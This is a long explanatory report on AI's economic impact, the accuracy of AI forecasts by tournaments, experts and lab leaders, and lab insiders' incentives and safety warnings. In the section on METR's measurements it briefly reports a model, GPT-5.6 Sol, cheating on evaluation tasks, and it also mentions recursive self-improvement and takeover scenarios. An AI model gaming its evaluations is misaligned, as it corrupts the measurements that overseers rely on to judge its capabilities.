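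About 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The website prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have drawn forecasts closer to past growth. The study is better evidence of what economists believe than of what will happen, though these limitations don't make 2.5% a bad forecast.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

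The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees in the study expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast amounts to a little under half a percentage point a year, which would be a welcome addition to US productivity growth of about 2% but far less than the upheaval some lab leaders describe.

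The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest. Their experience up to then was mostly with chatbots. OpenAI's average engineer switched to the company's agent only in December 2025, so an answer of "no effect" in this survey is weak evidence of what agents do once a firm uses them seriously.

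A smaller survey from May 2026 suggests that few firms had got that far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but, at most firms, shallow and mainly limited to subscriptions. The typical firm had made little capital investment to go with it, much like a factory that installed electric motors but kept its old building.

Some executives have nevertheless cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Executives who cut staff in anticipation of AI are not underestimating agents, though they may also be using AI to justify cuts they wanted anyway. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising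 AI because it sounded better than financial trouble.

### Failed pilots and tests of real work

The most quoted number about AI in business, that 95% of pilots fail, is weak evidence. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, which was based on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at industry conferences and a review of about 300 publicly described projects. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use.

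By those figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. A failure rate of three in four is still high, but it is well below 95%. The researchers also required a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved everyone a little time could count as a failure. They found that nearly 40% of organisations had deployed a general-purpose chatbot. The figures also predate most of the agents now on sale.

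Agents' results on tests of professional work vary widely with the type of work. In OpenAI's GDPval test in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a client would have accepted.

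Both percentages are out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since. But the cause of the twentyfold difference probably persists. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer and often needed several kinds of file to fit together. A manager who read about GDPval and a manager who tried the same agent on work like the freelance projects would form opposite impressions of it.

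Companies' own demonstrations are harder to judge. In May 2026 Google announced that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still took the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

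### Productivity and jobs in late 2026

If agents were already transforming the US economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study had forecast growth of 2.0% a year for the late 2020s.

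GDP grew much faster in the same quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Axios. But spending on data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses the computers productively. So one strong quarter during an investment boom is poor evidence that agents are making other firms more efficient.

The job figures are ambiguous. HRD America reported that unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, though the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to figures Fortune published in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month.

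Layoff figures would not show AI's effect on jobs if firms stopped hiring instead of firing workers. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. AI could be badly hurting young programmers' job prospects without changing the national figures much.

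The national figures therefore fit slow diffusion well. But they would probably look much the same if agents were one or two years away from large effects, because productivity statistics can't reflect work that firms haven't yet handed over to agents.

### When the workplace is an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the obvious exception to slow diffusion. They have no old factories to rebuild, their staff know the tools better than anyone, their software work is easy to check by computer, and they need no regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment. If agents speed up AI research, they produce better agents, which speed up research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

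In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its engineers went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises the three possible futures that Anthropic considers. Anthropic thinks the most likely is that software engineering keeps accelerating while people stay in control of the research. OpenAI has said it sees "early signs" of self-improvement.

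In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Citing an October securities filing, Infobae reported that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

The GitHub study showed that code volume is a bad measure of progress. Eight times the code brought 30% more releases there, so 45 times the code at Anthropic could mean a large acceleration or a modest one. The 26% figure is closer to what matters, but Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and Claude did the work under human supervision.

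Data on results are more persuasive. In November, OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. METR calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. AI assistance may have caused the speedup, but so might better data or a new method that people devised. The finding also covers only one kind of text at one company.

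If agents sped up AI research so much that their time horizons doubled every 65 days instead of every 131, those horizons would grow nearly fiftyfold in a year instead of sevenfold. Forecasts of slow improvement would be badly wrong, but it isn't clear how much sooner the insurer's manager would see a difference. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where trials can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Even a perfect drug designed by an AI would still have to go through those trials.

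Some of the other obstacles look less likely to last. Better agents could connect old records systems, learn unwritten rules by watching staff and write them down, and be reliable enough that nobody needs to check every claim. A new insurer could avoid reorganising by building its business around agents from the start. It would still need a licence and customers, but if it could settle claims at a tenth of the cost, the manager's firm might not have decades to adapt.

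## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been closer

Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed if the forecaster said clearly what would happen and how likely it was. Tournaments require forecasters to say both, but lab leaders rarely do, so their record is harder to judge.

### The Brier score

Most forecasting tournaments use a penalty that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

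(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their real opinion. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The penalty rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%, and to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%.

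In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. One question was the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. (No model received a medal, since only pupils can enter, but the institute counted a gold-level score.)

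The superforecasters' Brier penalty is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The experts thought the event nearly four times as likely, but their penalty is only about an eighth lower, because small probabilities all get similar Brier scores when the event happens.

For comparison, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts in tournaments and 0.195 for regular forecasters'. But one score of 0.95 doesn't prove that anyone forecast badly, because it takes many questions to tell bad judgment from bad luck. Something with a true chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries. A person who gave 2.3% to 43 unrelated events and saw one happen would have an excellent average score of about 0.02.

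### The rest of the 2022 tournament

The institute has reported outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Besides the olympiad, those 38 covered three well-known tests of language models, and the models scored higher on all three than most forecasters had expected.

| Test | Chance superforecasters gave to the actual result | Chance experts gave to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (contest mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
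| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives average penalties of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. However, the four results are not independent, because all of them reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

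*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar earlier surprise, in which professional superforecasters in a 2021 contest badly underestimated how fast scores on MATH and MMLU would rise.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experts did better on AI but had no advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

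The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture, but this made them more accurate only in AI. The AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did. Experts may also have been enthusiastic about their own fields, and AI happened to be the one where progress was fast. The tournament's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably apply.

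Educated members of the public also answered the questions and did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly where the bottom 3% of participants would be. The score covers every subject and doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, beat most of the human forecasters. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it perhaps slightly better than predicting no change but no better than extending the trend.

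Extending a trend can also fail badly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two points would have predicted about 6% by 2025, but OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024.

The institute also found that the people who had been most accurate so far did not hold distinctive views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good record of forecasting test scores over three years is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the rest of the century.

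### LEAP's forecasts a year later

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, began in the summer of 2025, so most of its questions are still open. Several of the panel's answers are already out of date.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by about three problems.

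Their forecasts in mathematics missed by more. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the fourth and hardest tier. LEAP's questions didn't cover that tier, but a model that scores 98% on it has very probably passed 75% on the easier ones.

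The institute also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems and an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appeared in November 2026, about a year after the forecasts came out.

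A forecast of 60% for something that happens gets a penalty of 0.16, which is respectable, while a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. But these scores don't reflect how long before the 2040 deadline the proof came. If an expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years works out at about 6% a year, which would make a proof within the first year or so a considerable surprise even to the typical expert.

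Forecasts on LEAP's question about agents can be checked against a firmer number. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast of 3 hours.

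Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months would have reached almost exactly the superforecasters' 3.5 hours by the end of December. METR's faster recent trend would have reached nearly six hours. The superforecasters therefore seem to have extended the slower trend.

### Where METR's measurements stand

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rose steeply over the same period but became less certain. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

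| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on scoring |

METR was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

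GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. eWeek (2026) reports estimates from 11.3 hours, if the cheating attempts count as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they count as successes. METR (2026) discloses in its own account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

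Faisal doesn't state a success rate. If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, then Astra's 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours. That is at least twice as long as any of LEAP's three groups expected by the end of 2026. It is also close to the eight hours that the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the work week is an 80% horizon, all three groups underestimated it by even more. The ratio comes from older models and shorter tasks, so the conversion is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of two for any of the forecasts for this year to be right.

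All three groups underestimated the pace, and the public did only slightly worse than the others on the end-of-year question. The longer forecasts differed more. If agents have reached eight hours, or do so in the next few months, the experts' forecast will have been about three years too late and the public's about ten.

### What the lab leaders said would happen

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. OpenAI, Anthropic and others sold agents that year, and programmers used them. But according to executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, most companies did not produce noticeably more because of agents.

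An agent that joins the workforce should presumably be able to do an employee's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models, which lead Epoch AI's capability index, and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee. On this reading, Altman's forecast was still unfulfilled almost a year after its deadline.

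His use of "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to score, because readers could defend taking it as either confidence or a hedge. His penalty is 0.09 if the word meant 30%, but 0.64 if it meant 80%.

Dario Amodei made a more specific forecast in March 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The deadline for the 90% forecast was September 2025. In October he said that the figure was already true of many teams at Anthropic, but the forecast was wrong for code in general. That same month Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the AI-written share of its own code at about half, and few ordinary companies can have been ahead of Google.

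Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and most people who heard him probably assumed he meant everyone's. If he meant Anthropic's, his prediction came true between a month and a year late. The company's securities filing gives a figure of over 90% for September 2026.

Some forecasts from the labs have held up. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out novel insights. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Many experts would have thought Altman's date too early.

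Other forecasts have been wrong even about what AI could do. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of that year, the best agent METR had tested still failed about half the time on software tasks that take a professional five hours.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It contains enough numbers for people to compare it with actual progress, and at first its timeline looked much too fast.

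Within months, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, were comparing the scenario with OpenAI's new GPT-5. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, but the actual figure was 75%. On one curve associated with the scenario, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time, reached four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and METR's best measurement the following April was still only 1.5 hours.

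By November 2026, others thought the scenario's schedule had been too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR study which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution to the research. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence.

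Two weeks later, Naam argued nearly the opposite. He said the scenario's time horizons at 80% success were more than 110 times longer than those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. His figures imply that in September 2026, AI could reliably handle internal tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right. Agents that reliably finish only short pieces of a researcher's work could still double the pace of research if they do thousands of those pieces a day. Their disagreement shows that whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow depends on the measure. The scenario was too fast on SWE-bench in 2025, may have been too slow on research, and was far too fast on ordinary work inside the labs.

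Cotra had earlier overestimated progress, but her January forecast may have underestimated it. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case progress had sped up. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, and she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

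If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is measured at 50% success, the January forecast was too low, and the outcome was near the top of the range she had thought likely. The March guess would then be too high by a factor of 2.5, unless a newer model closes the gap before the year ends. She was very well informed and was open about her mistake. A quantity that doubles every few months is very hard to forecast, because a forecast that is off by a few months is off by a factor of two.

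### Slow on tests, fast on the workplace

In these cases, tournament forecasters have generally underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and the public has underestimated it even more. Lab leaders have generally overestimated how much AI would do in the workplace and how soon.

As Karpathy pointed out, AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task with no answer key. Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on geopolitics, where assuming that little will change is usually right. The same assumption leads to large errors when they forecast AI. Lab leaders such as Altman see their models improve every month and control how fast they release them, but they don't control when other businesses, such as insurers, will change their procedures.

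The pattern has exceptions. Musk's forecast and the SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027* were both about ability, and both were too fast. Altman's forecast of novel insights was about right.

Some of the pattern also comes from the dates people chose. A forecast that something will happen in 2037 can be shown to be too slow as early as 2026, but a forecast of 2028 can't be shown to be too fast until 2028 is over. The LEAP forecasts that have already been shown to be wrong are therefore the slow ones. Executives' forecasts for this year or the next six months can only be shown to be too fast, because they count as successes if the event comes early.

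Questions about the level AI will reach by a fixed date avoid this problem, because a forecast can turn out too high or too low. The 2022 tournament included three such questions about language-model tests, and LEAP included one about the time horizon at the end of 2026. Forecasters predicted too little progress on all four. The finding that people underestimate AI on tests is therefore fairly solid, though it is based on few questions and applies to experts as well as the public.

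The case against the lab leaders rests on weaker evidence, because people remember a handful of bold statements and forget the rest. If an executive made 30 dated forecasts and got 24 right, a few accurate quotations could make her look always wrong or always right, depending on which forecasts were quoted. Similarly, someone who had heard only about the olympiad would think superforecasters were hopeless, although they did as well as the experts over 38 questions. The institute fixed its questions in 2022 and reported both good and bad results, but no organiser chose in advance which of the lab leaders' forecasts would be assessed.

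A fair comparison would ask insiders and outsiders the same questions and later check their answers. Anthropic's August 2026 survey comes close, since 91% of the staff who answered and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If it isn't, most of the public will have been more accurate than most of Anthropic's staff.

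## Whether people in the industry believe what they say

Whether a speaker believes a claim, gains from others believing it, and is right about it are separate questions. If AI can't make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, most of Anthropic's staff will have been wrong, but they may still have believed their answers. Lab leaders profit from bold forecasts, but this doesn't show that they are lying or that they are wrong.

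### Sincerity, interest and truth

Technology forecasts have combined financial interest, sincerity and accuracy in almost every way. Gordon Moore worked for a chip maker when he made his forecast about chips, seems to have meant it, and was right. Herbert Simon had no company to promote and seems to have meant his forecast too, but he was wrong by decades. If the prosecutors are right, Albert Saniger profited from claims about Nate's AI that he knew were false.

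A speaker can be insincere and still be right. Suppose a salesman told a client in January 2026 that an agent would be able to do a week's programming by December, and believed he was exaggerating to close a deal. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are accurate, his prediction was correct.

Knowing that an executive sincerely expects agents to do a week's work next year helps a listener only if executives with such expectations tend to be right.

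### How honest people come to believe what pays

The sums at stake are very large. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that the company closed the day worth about $1.76 trillion. In August, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put Dario Amodei's net worth at $15.5 billion. If nearly all of that was in Anthropic shares, a 10% fall in their price would have cost him about $1.5 billion. Fore also reports that Anthropic had begun asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, though candidates who want the job can guess which answer the company prefers.

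Some of the labs' critics have a stake as well. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, pays for outside safety groups such as Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of that money depends on the AI companies' stock market listings.

Money can change what people believe as well as what they say. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Each student then privately guessed what a judge would award, and close guesses earned a cash bonus. Among students who knew their side before reading the evidence, those on the motorcyclist's side guessed nearly $19,000 more on average than those on the driver's.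 The difference was about $7,000 among students who learned their side only after reading the evidence.

The students had no reason to lie, since a biased guess could lose them the bonus. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Similarly, an engineer who owns shares in a lab already knows her side whenever she reads a new result about AI agents.

Labs also attract people who already expect a lot from AI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

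Recruitment alone could produce a large difference in opinion. Suppose one software engineer in 20 expects agents to transform the economy within five years. If those engineers are ten times as likely as others to apply to a lab, they make up about a third of the applicants. If the lab also hires them at twice the rate of other applicants, they make up about half of its staff. A survey would then find such believers to be about ten times as common inside the lab as outside, even if everyone answered honestly and nobody had learned anything by working there.

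Colleagues reinforce each other's beliefs. If one researcher persuades nine others, a journalist who interviews all ten will hear the same forecast ten times, but most of the interviews will add little evidence to the first.

### How far an interested statement should move a listener

The bookkeeper who learned to discount executives' forecasts was in effect using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The same rule shows how much stronger a sacrifice can be than an announcement as evidence of what someone believes.

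Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the claim that agents will do most office work within five years. She thinks an AI company would announce this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. When the company does announce it, her new estimate is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

so the announcement has moved her from 20% to about 23%.

Now suppose that an engineer gives up valuable shares in order to warn the public that the claim is true. The listener thinks the engineer would do this 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives

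(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.56

or about 56%. All of these numbers are illustrative. The sacrifice counts for more because it is five times as likely if the claim is true, whereas the company's announcement is only about 1.2 times as likely.

Economists call an act like the engineer's a costly signal, because someone who didn't hold the belief would lose too much by doing it. But it proves only that she is sincere. If recruitment and self-interest influence belief strongly enough, engineers like her might sincerely believe the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false. Perfect proof of her sincerity would then raise the listener's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only about 27%.

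The listener also has to consider how she came to hear of the engineer. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the claim is false and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is true. The chance that at least one resigns is 63% if the claim is false and 99% if it is true. If she learns only that somebody at the lab has resigned in protest, her confidence in the claim should therefore rise from 20% to about 28%. It should rise to 56% if the person who resigned is an engineer she had picked out in advance.

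### What founders said before there was money in it

Old statements are useful evidence of what people in the industry believe, because the speaker may have had less to sell at the time. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from December 2024, collects many of them. In February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

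He said similar things in private that year. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

This is good evidence that Altman didn't invent his worries to sell ChatGPT, but the email was also a pitch to Musk, a billionaire who had already called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and who later helped fund OpenAI. Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff could still earn as much as people at a successful start-up.

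Altman's early warnings were about danger and gave no date. Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 is better evidence of what founders believed about the pace of AI progress. He made it about a year after co-founding DeepMind, when he already had a company to promote but not the money that came later. He gave the same date in a 2023 interview, nine years after Google bought DeepMind, so Google's money doesn't seem to have changed his forecast.

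The essay also argues that if warnings of extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies would be making them. In late 2024 only Musk did so explicitly. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown about eightfold in value in two years by selling AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, fearing that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

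At least one technology chief thought the warnings were bad for Facebook's business, but they may be good for a start-up. A company with billions of users has a lot to lose from frightened lawmakers, while a new lab with no product may need a dramatic story. A reader of the essay raised a similar objection, that companies' interests differ with their market strategies.

In 2024 the founders seemed to grow more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman published an essay about the future that didn't mention extinction, and Amodei wrote 14,000 words on how well things might go. Another essay treats this as further evidence that alarm was never a sales technique. But in September 2026 the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Their companies' valuations were far higher by then, so neither the theory that founders raise alarm to increase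 sales nor the theory that they stop once they succeed fits the whole period.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

That call for a slowdown came after Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, quit in a post on X earlier in September. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

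Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and that employees there receive their first shares after six. If he had cared only about money, he could have waited two more months. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Coxon's resignation is imperfect evidence that he believed what he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. His post had more than 115 million views within days, and some people would give up a lot for that much attention. But he also said he was leaving the industry, and his accusation was narrower than an attention-seeker's might have been. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he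 had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals.

Coxon's post also suggests that the belief is less widespread than he implied. In it, he complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

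Hubinger and Marks gave up much less than Coxon, since both kept their jobs. Their work would also matter less if AI were safe. Still, a company about to sell shares would be unlikely to have its head of alignment announce that it had no plan.

Marks's remark has two possible explanations. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more. Or they may have been worried before they joined, since Anthropic recruited most of its earliest employees from people already worried about AI, and early employees tend to become senior. Comparing the same people's opinions before and after they joined would help to separate the two explanations.

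People outside the labs share this concern, so holding it does not depend on owning lab shares. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Neither question was limited to a single decade, so Hubinger's figure is more alarming than it looks beside these.

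How much someone fears extinction from AI is only a rough guide to how fast they expect it to progress. If Hubinger thinks that AI powerful enough to kill everyone would have a 50% chance of doing so, his 10% estimate of extinction risk implies only a 20% chance that such AI arrives by 2036. The typical expert on the LEAP panel gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Hubinger could be far more frightened than most experts while expecting only slightly faster progress. Coxon's "end of the decade" is much harder to reconcile with the panel's dates.

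In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but they were asking for something that could hold back their own employers. They were a minority of lab employees, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000, though many of those are not researchers.

Some insiders have gone against their own interest in the opposite direction. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I'm just stuck'* that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he had concluded that AI labs were tremendously overvalued. He said so publicly while holding $700,000 of OpenAI equity. Ho's claim was about the companies' value, and agents can improve very fast without making their owners rich. But anyone who counts Coxon's sacrifice as evidence should also count Ho's candour, even though far fewer people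 have heard of him.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

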